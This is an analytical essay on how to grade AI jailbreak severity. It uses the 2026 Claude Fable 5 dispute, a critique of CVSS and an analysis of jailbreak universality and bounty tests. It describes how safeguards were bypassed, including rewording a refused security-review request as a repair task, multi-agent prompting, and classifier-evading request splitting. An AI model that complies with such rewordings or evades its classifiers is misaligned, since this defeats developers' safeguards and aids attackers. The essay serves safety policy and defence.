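# Grading the Seriousness of AI Jailbreaks by Universality and Hazard of the Unlocked Content

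## What a jailbreak is, and the dispute over Claude Fable 5

A jailbreak is one or more inputs that make an AI model produce output its developer built safeguards to prevent. A jailbreak might get a chatbot to write an insult, or to help with task after task in breaking into computer networks. Grading jailbreaks by severity is meant to help developers decide which to fix first and governments decide when to step in. Proposed criteria include the range of harmful requests a technique unlocks, how much the output adds to what an attacker could already do, how reliably the technique works, and how easily someone else could find or use it. In June 2026 the AI industry had no agreed way of applying such criteria, and a disagreement over a single jailbreak took a commercial model off the market worldwide for almost three weeks.

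### How a model comes to refuse

Large language models are programs that produce text, including computer code, by repeatedly predicting what comes next. They learn to do this from enormous quantities of writing, some of which contains dangerous information. Without further training, a model will often continue from a dangerous request much as it would from a harmless one. Developers therefore give it safety training, which adjusts the model so that it tends to decline requests they consider dangerous.

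Training makes a model tend to refuse harmful requests but doesn't guarantee that it will. The model learns an approximate boundary between requests to answer and requests to refuse from a finite set of examples. Because requests can be phrased in endless ways, some harmful ones end up on the wrong side. Ben Hayum makes this point in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He argues that better data sharpens the boundary, but no model generalises perfectly from its data, so in principle every model is open to jailbreaks.

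For that reason some developers add a second layer, the safety classifier. This is a separate, smaller AI system that scans requests and answers and blocks those it scores as dangerous. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, told the journalist Justin Hendrix (2026), in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*, that the main model deliberates about a request and is "smart but also can be tricked because it's smart". He thinks the classifier should be harder to trick because it is a much cruder program.

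A classifier can let a dangerous request through or block a harmless one, and reducing the first error generally increases the second. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, manages this tradeoff by sorting cybersecurity requests into rough bands, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Requests to build a chain of exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws) are clearly harmful. Requests to find the security flaws in a program are ambiguous, because both the program's owner and an attacker would want the answer. Anthropic's classifiers block both bands, and the company deliberately sets them to block a third band of requests that are probably benign but carry a small chance of harm, which it calls the safety margin. The margin makes it less likely that a dangerous request gets through, but it also causes the system to refuse some reasonable requests.

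Given these layers, "getting past the safeguards" can mean several different things. Someone who persuades a model not to refuse has overcome only its safety training, and a classifier may still block the answer. Someone who words a request so that the classifier does not react may still meet a refusal from the model. Someone who gets past both may have obtained only an answer within the safety margin, which the developer blocked as a precaution and which would not have helped anyone do harm. All three might announce a jailbreak, and in June 2026 two parties announced jailbreaks of the same model within a few days of each other.

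### The release and the first claim

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work, under a programme named Project Glasswing. Fable 5 went to the general public with the strongest safeguards Anthropic had yet put on a model, including a much larger safety margin than in any earlier launch. Anthropic rates Mythos 5 above every other model, and above all but the most skilled human experts, at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Anyone who removed Fable 5's protections would therefore, in principle, have Mythos 5, which explains much of the alarm that followed.

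Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), private firms and its own staff had spent thousands of hours before launch trying to break the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that opens up a wide range of harmful capabilities. It expected that somebody eventually would find one. However, according to CNAS, Anthropic's own documentation for Fable 5 reported that in pre-launch testing AISI had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours, and had extended it within days to longer sessions in which the model works through a task in many steps.

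Shortly after Fable 5's release, Pliny the Liberator, a hacker well known for jailbreaking AI models, made the first public claim of a jailbreak, posting on X that the model had been "liberated" through elaborate prompting with several AI agents. The post listed useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, with screenshots, and Pliny also released what purported to be the model's internal instructions. Anthropic rejected the claim, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. A spokesperson said that the method got the model to continue despite its conversational refusals, a long-standing weakness of nearly all language models, but did not affect the separate classifiers. The company added that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest held only general, publicly available information. One possible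 explanation for the first point is that Fable 5 hands blocked requests to an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Anthropic based its denial on a narrow definition, telling SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and also give meaningful help towards something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Under that definition, no jailbreak can be harmless. Three weeks later Anthropic defined jailbreaks as techniques that bypass a model's safeguards, and included a class for minor ones. The later definition is more convenient because it separates whether a safeguard failed from how much the failure matters. Under it, Pliny may well have jailbroken the model's safety training, though only weakly if Anthropic's reading of the outputs is right.

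### The Amazon report and the export-control order

The second claim came from researchers at Amazon, which hosts Anthropic's models on its cloud service. They had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the concern to the White House. PBS dates his warning to Friday 12 June, while Politico, as summarised in Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model*, dates Amazon's approach to the Thursday before.

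Accounts of what happened next differ. Administration officials told the Wall Street Journal that they had spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. A source familiar with Anthropic's position told Fortune that the company suddenly got 90 minutes to take it down, with no prior word of a national security threat. Both could be true if the ultimatum came after a day of talks, but then the two sides must have understood those talks very differently. Financial Express also relays a Semafor report that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the same method. The basis for that suspicion is unclear, and Anthropic said officials had never raised it with the company.

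On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the Department of Commerce. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether they were inside or outside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to CNAS, no government had used export-control powers to restrict an AI model before.

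The order lasted eighteen days. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to over 100 US companies and federal agencies, by Fortune's (2026) count. Meanwhile Anthropic trained a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report, and said that it blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July. Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both the old and the new safeguards and judged them extraordinarily strong, although the failure of the old ones had led another part of the department to act.

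### What each side said about the finding

On the day of the order, Anthropic described the finding as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said the government had so far given it only "verbal evidence". A narrow jailbreak, unlike a universal one, unlocks only one or a few specific requests. The company said that the technique essentially meant asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, that the flaws it found were minor and already public, and that other available models could find them too. Anthropic complied with the order but argued that if such a limited finding justified recalling a model with hundreds of millions of users, the same standard would halt almost every new release in the industry. By 30 June it had lowered its assessment and classed the finding as a minor jailbreak, a category that mostly covers cases that enter the safety margin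 but stop short of the core harmful behaviours.

The administration described it as a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner", as quoted by CNAS. That description gives a reason to believe that the bypass was real, but little information about what anyone could do with it. Officials who spoke anonymously to Axios complained mostly about Anthropic's conduct. They said that the company had released Fable 5 without waiting for a new federal clearinghouse that could have approved it, and that it had known a jailbreak might occur. "They came to every fork in the road and took the wrong fork," one of them said, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*. The complaint that Anthropic knew a jailbreak might occur is weak as it stands, since the company had said publicly that some jailbreaks were inevitable, and they are inevitable for every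 competing model too.

David Sacks, the venture capitalist whom President Trump had earlier made his adviser on AI, gave the fullest defence of the order, which he presented as his own understanding after conversations with people inside and outside government. The blogger thezvi, who thought the order absurd but declined to say that Anthropic was clearly right on the facts, took this defence for the official story in *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable*. In thezvi's summary, a trusted partner had found a jailbreak, Amazon and the White House thought it serious while Anthropic did not, and the administration would lift the controls once Anthropic fixed it. Events did follow the course Sacks had laid out, which shows that the offer was sincere but not that the jailbreak was dangerous, since Anthropic had reason to patch even a trivial flaw to bring its product back.

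Stamos disagreed. He had helped organise an open letter in which more than 100 security experts and executives asked the government to lift the controls. He told Hendrix he saw no evidence that Amazon had got anything from Fable 5 that it could not have got from other public models. He said the researchers had bypassed a protection that "doesn't even exist on other models". He also distinguished Amazon's results from what makes Mythos unusual. Amazon got individual flaws and pieces of demonstration code, whereas Mythos can work for hours through something as large as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and then write complete working attacks. Amazon did not claim to have got Fable 5 to do that. Stamos said officials might have overreacted to something they did not fully understand or, less charitably, might have been punishing a company out of political favour.

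Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the firm Luta Security, was apparently the only outside expert to have read Amazon's paper. She wrote in a public response, which thezvi reproduces in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, that the researchers had used open-source code with publicly documented vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that test the repairs. She thought none of this should have triggered an export control, and thezvi concluded from her account that there had been no jailbreak.

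That conclusion goes a little too far. Fable 5 refused a request, then provided much of what it had withheld when the request was reworded. Anthropic itself calls this a bypass of a borderline safeguard. But Moussouris's description is relevant to how serious the bypass was. Anthropic described code demonstrating an exploit, while she described test scripts that people had to assemble by hand. Both may be describing the same code, since a script that checks whether a vulnerability is fixed often works by trying to exploit it. Defenders write such scripts every day, and an attacker could learn something from one.

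### A dispute without a common measure

By the end of June, those who had seen the report largely agreed on the facts. A reworded request had got Fable 5 to do security work it had just refused, on flaws that were either public or planted. The work included one demonstration of an exploit. The parties still disagreed about how bad this was because they were measuring different things. Anthropic pointed to the small range of what the technique unlocked, Stamos compared Fable 5 with its rivals, and Moussouris emphasized the manual labour involved. The administration relied on the standing of the people who reported the problem and on the power of the model behind the safeguards. According to Fortune, the administration said it feared hostile actors would bypass the guardrails, a concern about what might come next as much as about what Amazon had already done.

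The administration's critics gave that worry too little credit. If a simple rewording defeats one safeguard, it is reasonable to ask whether the same trick would work on harder targets and more dangerous tasks. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models does not answer this, since it covers only the outputs Amazon obtained. Stamos's point that Amazon claimed nothing more is only modestly reassuring, because nobody has said how hard the researchers tried to go further. Outside observers had even less information. Techzine agreed with Anthropic that the jailbreak was "minor" at most, but admitted to knowing very little about the specifics.

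There was also no procedure for settling such questions. CyberScoop quoted Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, on "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking". Anthropic conceded that developers had no agreed standard for deciding which findings were urgent, and that governments had none for deciding when to act. It announced that it was drafting a shared severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Such a scale would have required each party to say which properties of the finding it was judging, and on what evidence. It would also have had to answer the central question in the dispute, which was what criteria make one jailbreak more serious than another and how much weight each criterion should get.

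## Why ease of exploitation misjudges a jailbreak

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10, and vendors, security teams and regulators have used it for nearly two decades. Anthropic modeled its proposed jailbreak scale on CVSS, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), an essay for security practitioners. CVSS itself, however, gives trivial and catastrophic jailbreaks nearly the same score.

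### What CVSS measures

FIRST, a US non-profit that supports computer security response teams, maintains CVSS and released version 4.0 in November 2023. Under the specification, FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), an analyst picks values for eleven base metrics. Five of them describe exploitability, meaning how hard it is to carry out the attack:

- Attack vector records where the attacker has to be, from anywhere on the internet to physically touching the device.
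- Attack complexity records whether the attacker must defeat security features designed to stop exploits.
- Attack requirements record whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's full control, such as timing.
- Privileges required records what access rights the attacker needs beforehand.
- User interaction records whether somebody other than the attacker has to do something, such as open a file.

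The other six metrics describe impact. An attack can damage confidentiality (someone reads information they shouldn't), integrity (someone alters data) or availability (the system slows down or stops). The analyst rates each kind of damage as high, low or none, once for the vulnerable system and once for "subsequent systems", meaning other systems the attack could affect.

The chosen values form a string called a vector. The designers sorted about 15 million possible vectors into 270 sets of roughly equal severity, asked experts to rank the sets, and gave each set a score in a lookup table. Small adjustments to that score distinguish the vectors within a set. Two flaws with the same vector therefore always get the same score.

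Analysts can refine the result with optional metrics. A threat metric covers whether attackers are already using the flaw, and environmental metrics let the organisation that runs the software adjust the score to its own situation. When analysts leave these blank, the calculation assumes the worst case. Software makers and public databases typically publish only the base score. FIRST also lists factors outside CVSS that organisations should weigh separately, including the number of customers affected and "life or property threatened".

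### Two jailbreaks with one vector

Suppose one jailbreak gets a public chatbot to swear, and another gets it to give expert help with a mass-casualty weapon. Both attacks work over the internet. Neither needs special privileges, since FIRST generally doesn't count accounts that people can create for themselves. Neither requires action by a second person, and if the wording works repeatedly, attack complexity is low for both.

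Impact is harder to judge. In both cases the chatbot keeps running and nobody alters its stored data. A strict analyst might record no impact for either jailbreak. A more generous one might record a low loss of integrity, because the attacker made the system produce output its owner had forbidden. That reasoning applies equally to swearing and to weapons advice, so both jailbreaks get the same vector and the same score. The vector describes a low-complexity attack over the network that requires no special conditions, privileges or participation by another person, and its only impact is a low loss of integrity in the chatbot itself.

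Someone determined to separate them could read the metrics differently. FIRST sorts the metrics into six groups and gives each a level, with 0 the most severe. The groups cover, in order, reach and access, complexity, damage to the vulnerable system, damage downstream, known exploitation, and damage weighted by the organisation's needs. The table shows how three alternative readings of the weapons jailbreak change the levels.

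| Jailbreak and reading | Change to the vector | Levels of the six groups |
|---|---|---|
| Swearing | None | 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1 |
| Weapons help, read the same way | None | 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1 |
| Weapons help, with a classifier counted as an obstacle | Attack complexity becomes high | 0, **1**, 2, 2, 0, 1 |
| Weapons help, with dangerous knowledge counted as restricted information | Confidentiality loss becomes high | 0, 0, **1**, 2, 0, **0** |
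| Weapons help, with the operator recording a threat to human safety | Adds a safety value | 0, 0, 2, **0**, 0, 1 |

If a developer runs a classifier on questions about weapons but not on swearing, a weapons jailbreak has to get past an extra layer of protection. An analyst who counts that layer records high complexity, which lowers the severity score and ranks the weapons jailbreak below the swearing one, even though it is more dangerous.

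The confidentiality reading puts them in the right order but fits FIRST's definition poorly. FIRST allows a high rating when an attacker obtains only some restricted information, such as an administrator's password, if the disclosure has a direct and serious impact. A low rating means no serious loss to the vulnerable system, and weapons advice causes the chatbot no such loss. Even under this reading, expert help with a weapon gets the same confidentiality rating as a stolen password.

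### The argument against ranking by ease

The case against using such a score to rank jailbreaks has three premises:

1. Most jailbreaks need only text and an ordinary account, so ease of exploitation hardly varies between them.
2. The harm falls on third parties, whereas the impact metrics mostly cover computer systems.
3. Jailbreaks differ greatly in the content they unlock, from swearing to weapons.

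If all three hold, the remaining differences between scores come from small variations in ease or from analysts' judgement calls, and a ranking by score is close to random with respect to harm.

The word "random" is accurate only if ease and harm are unrelated. They may well be inversely related, because a developer who guards the most dangerous content most heavily makes that content the hardest to unlock. A score that rises with ease would then tend to rank the worst jailbreaks lowest, which is worse than random. But a simple trick that defeats every safeguard at once would be both easy and dangerous, and the score would correctly rank it high. Which pattern is more common depends on how each developer builds its safeguards.

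### How much ease varies

In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) tested how well conventional scores separate attacks on language models. They scored 56 published attacks, eight from each of seven classes, under each of four systems. Two of the classes were white-box jailbreaks, which generally exploit access to a model's internals, and black-box jailbreaks, which work from outside.

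Their CVSS vectors followed the style of version 3, which has exploitability metrics similar to those of version 4.0 but no safety values. The other three systems were DREAD, the OWASP Risk Rating and SSVC. DREAD averages five ratings out of ten, including damage and reproducibility. The OWASP Risk Rating combines fifteen factors here, including harm to the organisation's finances and reputation. SSVC is a decision procedure that sorts flaws by how soon someone should act on them.

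The results largely support the first premise. The attack vector was "network" for 55 of the 56 attacks. Of the sixteen jailbreaks, thirteen needed no privileges and fourteen needed no action by another person. Only attack complexity varied much across the whole study, with six of the sixteen jailbreaks rated high. The impact metrics were little better at separating jailbreaks. All sixteen were rated as causing low confidentiality loss and no availability loss.

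Each of the four systems placed all sixteen jailbreaks in just two bands, counting from the published scores:

| Scoring system | Higher band | Lower band |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS | 12 High | 4 Medium |
| DREAD | 10 High | 6 Medium |
| OWASP Risk Rating | 12 High | 4 Medium |
| SSVC | 12 Immediate | 4 Scheduled |

The systems also disagreed about which jailbreaks belonged in the lower band. One black-box technique scored 8.2 under CVSS, the joint highest in its class, but SSVC placed it in the lower band. Another scored 6.5 under CVSS, but SSVC marked it for immediate action. The two CVSS scores differ only because the scorers judged the loss of integrity to be high for the first technique and low for the second.

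This last detail suggests that CVSS doesn't rank jailbreaks by ease alone. Mansour Bahar and Wazan conclude that black-box jailbreaks are easier to reproduce than white-box ones, yet the white-box attacks have the higher average score, about 7.7 against 7.0. They score higher because the scorers gave all eight of them a high loss of integrity and a "changed" scope, meaning that the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component. So the ranking partly reflects how the scorers applied impact metrics that don't fit the case, and this predicts harm no better than ease does.

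The study calls for serious caution. Three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI) scored the attacks, and the researchers averaged their answers and reviewed the reasoning. They report that the models sometimes relied on memorised values. For example, GPT-4o gave two different attacks identical OWASP scores and revised them only when told to produce distinct evaluations. In another case, the researchers used a leading question to get GPT-4o to change its answer on integrity. Two white-box attacks received different scores, 7.5 and 7.1, despite having identical CVSS vectors.

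Their check on the method isn't very reassuring either. They had the models score nine known software flaws and compared the answers with the official ones. The CVSS vectors matched fully in seven cases, but the SSVC values in only one. The official CVSS scores were also public, so the models may have seen them in training.

These problems could help explain the main finding, that scores vary little from attack to attack. Scorers who reuse remembered values will produce little variation, and averaging three sets of ratings narrows the spread further. Little variation isn't necessarily a mistake either, because equally dangerous attacks should get similar scores. The study can't show that CVSS misranks jailbreaks, because it has no independent measure of how harmful each one is. It does support the narrower conclusion that several of the metrics barely differ between these attacks. For example,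 attacks on an online chatbot all arrive over the network, which is clear without a human expert.

The study also scored techniques without tying each one to a particular harmful request, even though the same technique could produce an insult or a recipe for a toxin. This may be why DREAD's damage ratings for the jailbreaks all fell between 6 and 9. Damage ratings can reflect the difference between swearing and weapons, but only if the scorer knows which of them the jailbreak produced.

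Reviews that rate whole categories of attack have the same limitation. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) covers 198 works on attacks and defences, narrowed from 2,217 search results, and gives each type of threat a severity level. These levels help a company decide where to concentrate its security work, but they don't show how a particular jailbreak compares with others, which is what someone who has just received a report of one needs to know.

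Some jailbreaks do take far more work to find than others, though. Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's refusal by rewording a request, whereas Anthropic said that testers had spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. CVSS deliberately leaves out this effort. FIRST tells analysts to assume that the attacker has perfect knowledge of the vulnerability and to disregard how anyone discovered it. Attack complexity also excludes the time and number of attempts an attacker needs. The first premise therefore holds only for the kind of ease that CVSS records.

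Including the effort needed to find a jailbreak wouldn't fix the score. A researcher might spend a week getting a heavily guarded children's chatbot to swear, but the harm would still be minor. CVSS's own adjustment for known exploitation could make the error worse. A swearing jailbreak shared on social media would count as actively used, while a weapons jailbreak known only to the team that found it would count as unreported and score lower.

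### What the safety values repair

The second premise needs more qualification because version 4.0 can record harm to people. An analyst can enter the value "Safety" for downstream damage when exploiting a flaw could predictably cause at least a major injury to one person. The designers had in mind systems whose failure can hurt someone, such as medical pumps.

The Safety value has a large effect on the downstream group. *CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ4*, a decision table from CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, lists all 48 combinations of downstream impact. Exactly the 21 that contain a safety value reach the most severe level. An analyst who enters Safety for the weapons jailbreak but not for the swearing one will therefore correctly rate the weapons jailbreak as more severe.

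That is a real improvement, but it depends on who enters the safety rating. The base metrics do not include safety. Only the organisation that runs the software can make safety affect the score, through the environmental metrics. The supplier may flag a safety concern as supplemental information, but this does not change the score. This arrangement makes sense for a hospital assessing its own pumps, since the hospital knows which patients are at risk. But the potential victims of a weapon built with a chatbot's help have no particular connection to the companies that use the chatbot. Those companies could each enter a different safety rating for the same jailbreak, and the published base score would stay the same.

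The value may also not apply to weapons advice. FIRST reserves it for people who can be "predictably injured", and tells analysts to limit impacts to a final outcome they are confident the attacker can achieve. Someone with a chatbot's answer would still need materials, equipment, practical skill and the intention to kill to carry out a mass-casualty attack. An analyst could reasonably decide that the injury is not predictable enough, and the two jailbreaks would tie again.

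If the analyst does enter Safety, the value doesn't show how severe the harm is. FIRST takes its injury categories from IEC 61508, an industrial safety standard that separates major injuries, one death and several deaths, but CVSS gives all three the same value. Help with poisoning one person would therefore get the same safety rating as help with killing thousands.

CVSS's rules for downstream damage can also rank dangerous jailbreaks oddly. If a jailbreak helps someone break into other computers, a generous analyst could record high damage to those computers, which counts even in the base score. A jailbreak that helps with a biological weapon damages no computers, so CVSS would rank it lower unless someone enters a safety value.

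### Where ease belongs

Ease of exploitation still matters. Suppose two jailbreaks yield the same help with the same weapon, but one is a sentence that anybody can paste into a chatbot and the other takes a specialist several days. The pasted sentence is worse because more people could use it before the developer fixes it. The expected harm from a jailbreak is roughly the number of people who try to misuse it, multiplied by the chance that each succeeds, multiplied by the harm done when one does. Ease affects the first two factors, and the hazard of the content determines the third.

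Because these quantities multiply, ease cannot make up for an absence of hazard. A million people getting a chatbot to swear does very little harm. Between the extremes, however, greater ease can outweigh lower hazard. A one-step jailbreak for writing convincing fraud messages might attract thousands of criminals and could easily do more harm in a year than a difficult jailbreak that gives slightly better advice about a weapon almost nobody could build. Ranking by hazard and using ease only to break ties would get this case wrong.

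Security practitioners' complaints about CVSS suggest a different correction, which is to account more for exploitation. They object that its base score doesn't reflect whether attackers are using a flaw. Resilient Cyber cites research finding that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone is equivalent to choosing at random. It also reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has replaced CVSS-based repair deadlines for federal agencies with SSVC. Another popular remedy, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days.

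Considering the likelihood of exploitation helps with software because many serious flaws never attract an attacker, and fixing those first largely wastes time. Doing the same for jailbreaks would favour the most widely used ones. Popular jailbreaks aren't necessarily harmful, and a dangerous one may need only a single user to cause harm. A forecast of use would be valuable alongside a measure of hazard, but not as a replacement for it.

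The essay also argues that severity depends on where a model runs. The same technique can be far more serious against a model that can act on its own inside a company's live systems than against a customer service chatbot. Severity also depends on what the user asks for and whether the technique still works on dangerous requests. Getting a chatbot to swear is weak evidence that the same wording would get it to discuss weapons, and an analyst can only find out by trying the technique on more than one kind of request.

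## Universality: how much one technique unlocks

A jailbreak's universality is the range of harmful requests it unlocks. Anthropic relied on this criterion most heavily in June 2026, when it called Amazon's finding narrow. But people use "universal" in at least four senses, and a technique can be universal in one sense and narrow in another.

### What "universal" can refer to

Universality usually refers to how well a jailbreak works across requests within one domain, such as chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, defines a universal jailbreak as a prompting approach that reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of requests in a domain and yields highly detailed answers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues have in mind a non-expert attempting a long technical process, who cannot check the answers, needs help with most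 of the steps, and needs specifics that general knowledge does not supply. Xander Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work testing models at AISI, similarly describes a recipe that someone can reuse over the many exchanges a harmful process requires.

A technique can also work across several domains. CNAS gives the example of "Do Anything Now", text from ChatGPT's early days that users could add to almost any forbidden question, whether about hacking, weapons or sex. Such breadth is harder to interpret now because developers guard some domains far more heavily than others. Davies said his team took about five hours to jailbreak one model on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful topics. A technique that worked on all those other topics but failed on biology would unlock most of what the model refuses, but not the content the developer had worked hardest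 to protect.

The third sense of universality is breadth across models. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the scoring scheme of a jailbreak bounty programme, counts breadth across models and vendors separately from flexibility across subjects. This makes sense because an attacker needs a technique to work on only one capable model, so one that also works on three others adds little to what that attacker can do today. Breadth across models matters more once somebody reports the technique, because a fix by one developer leaves the others' models exposed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, point out that the non-disclosure agreements in developers' bounty programmes leave it unclear whether a researcher may warn the other companies.

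Finally, a technique may work for a single answer, for a longer conversation, or for an agentic session, in which the model carries out a many-step task. CNAS treats this as a separate property, which it calls depth. Depth is hard to achieve against a classifier that watches the whole exchange. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, describes a system in which the classifier checks the answer while the model is writing it, and a single flag blocks everything that follows. If a technique avoids a flag in 95% of exchanges and one flag ends the session, it would survive a hundred exchanges only about 0.6% of the time. A technique that handles almost any single question could therefore be useless for a long intrusion into a network. This may be why AISI needed hours to jailbreak Fable 5 for single exchanges and days for agentic work.

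### Anthropic's three classes

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks into three classes:

- A minor jailbreak, the class to which Anthropic assigned Amazon's finding, reaches only the safety margin or sometimes the ambiguous band.
- A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific behaviour that the developer did mean to block. Anthropic considers these typically low to moderate in severity, because the narrowness limits the attacker.
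- A universal jailbreak unlocks an entire class of harmful behaviours.

On 30 June 2026 Anthropic said it expected many minor jailbreaks of Fable 5 and some narrow harmful ones, and that nobody had yet found a universal one.

Only the last two classes differ in breadth. A jailbreak is minor because of the kind of request it lets through, so a technique that opened every request in the safety margin would still be minor. The classes also have no numerical thresholds. "A wide range" of harmful behaviours could mean half of them or nearly all, and whether anyone has found a universal jailbreak can depend on which meaning is used.

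### How many requests make a jailbreak universal

Anthropic's tests are more precise. For its 2024 bounty test, the company invited 405 of 800 applicants through HackerOne, a platform for security bug bounties. Sharma and colleagues count 183 of them as active participants. Participants had to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guarded by classifiers, to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that an unguarded version of the model would give. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of the questions were answered, and paid out $95,000 in all.

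FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI safeguards, used a lower threshold for its public ranking of models. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) defines a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five domains.

| Test | Requests | Universal if one technique | What each answer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, 2024 bounty | Ten, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | answers all ten | Give at least half the detail of an unguarded model |
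| Cunningham and colleagues, January 2026 | Eight, on the same weapons | answers all eight | Give at least half the detail of an unguarded model |
| Timm and colleagues, July 2026 | Sets of requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, cyber | succeeds on more than 75% in any one domain | Comply with the request |

Whether a jailbreak counts as universal can depend on the threshold. None of the 113 reports in the 2024 test answered all ten questions, so Anthropic concluded that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. But nine reports answered more than six. Cunningham and colleagues, restating the definition from the earlier paper, call a jailbreak universal if it works on "a majority" of the target questions. All nine reports would meet that definition, and any that answered at least eight questions would also pass FAR.AI's threshold.

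Sharma and colleagues fairly reply that many of the high-scoring answers deserved lower scores. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly innocent, and others got very long answers that collected points through volume. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five questions, and the best participant reached six by combining all their reports. But participants needed only half that detail to be paid and had little reason to push further, so the strict figures may understate what they could have got.

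### Why breadth matters

Suppose a harmful project needs k different answers from the model, and a technique obtains each one independently with probability q. The chance of obtaining all of them is q^k. For a project with ten steps, that is about 0.1% when q is 0.5, 6% when q is 0.75, and 60% when q is 0.95. A technique that unlocks half a domain is therefore far less than half as dangerous as one that unlocks nearly all of it. A technique that only just passes FAR.AI's threshold would complete a ten-step project about one time in eighteen, so the threshold looks fairly lenient on this model.

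Sharma and colleagues use a similar model. Guided by their most successful participant, they assumed that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets partial information. They conclude that the safeguards could reduce the help an attacker gets by several orders of magnitude in processes with many steps, though they stress that the model is only illustrative. If partial information were worthless, the attacker would complete ten steps about 0.6% of the time. Anthropic similarly argues in Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), the draft grading scale it published in July 2026, that a broader technique is more likely to cover every step of a harm that takes several.

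### Where the model fails

The formula assumes that success on one question is independent of success on the others. In practice, a classifier that recognises a technique will probably block it on all ten questions, and one that doesn't may miss it on all ten. In the extreme case, the classifier either blocks all ten or misses all ten. If the technique has a 50% chance of going unrecognised, the attacker then gets all ten answers half the time, about 500 times more often than the formula predicts from a 50% success rate on each question.

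The 2024 results point to this kind of clustering. Nine reports answered more than six questions. If every question had been as easy as the easiest one, which slightly more than 30 reports answered, and successes had been independent, only about one to three reports should have answered that many. The range depends on whether the total of 113 includes 28 reports that the researchers set aside as not applicable. Some participants had evidently found techniques, or had skills, that helped with many questions.

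Uneven difficulty works in the opposite direction. Only four reports answered the hardest question. Suppose a project needs ten answers, and a technique obtains nine of them 95% of the time and the tenth only 5% of the time. The average success rate is 86%, from which the formula gives a 22% chance of completing the project. The true chance is about 3%, because the project can't be completed without the tenth answer. Average success rates, including FAR.AI's, don't reveal this problem, so a technique could pass the 75% mark while failing every time on the hardest fifth of the requests.

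The attacker may also be able to get some of the answers elsewhere. If seven of the ten are in textbooks, or a less careful company's model will supply them, k falls from ten to three, and a technique that works half the time now completes the project 12.5% of the time. The remaining steps are the bottleneck, and only breadth across them matters. A technique that unlocks 90% of a domain but not the bottleneck leaves the attacker stuck, while one that unlocks only the bottleneck may be all the attacker needs. How informative a universality figure is therefore depends on the choice of test questions, and Sharma and colleagues recommend using ones that malicious actors would need answered.

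A jailbreak's answers must also be right to be useful to an attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested two techniques that evade classifiers by breaking up requests and disguising answers, and measured the model's performance on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Claude Opus 4 got 74.2% right normally, 49% under one technique and 32.3% under the other. If the steps of a project were as hard as these questions, the model would get ten in a row right about 5% of the time without a jailbreak, and less than 0.1% of the time under the milder technique. Sharma and colleagues therefore go too far in saying that a universal jailbreak effectively turns a model into one without safeguards, since some techniques unlock everything but make many of the answers wrong. But the gap between the two techniques suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less, as Cunningham and colleagues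 acknowledge.

### The evidence since 2024

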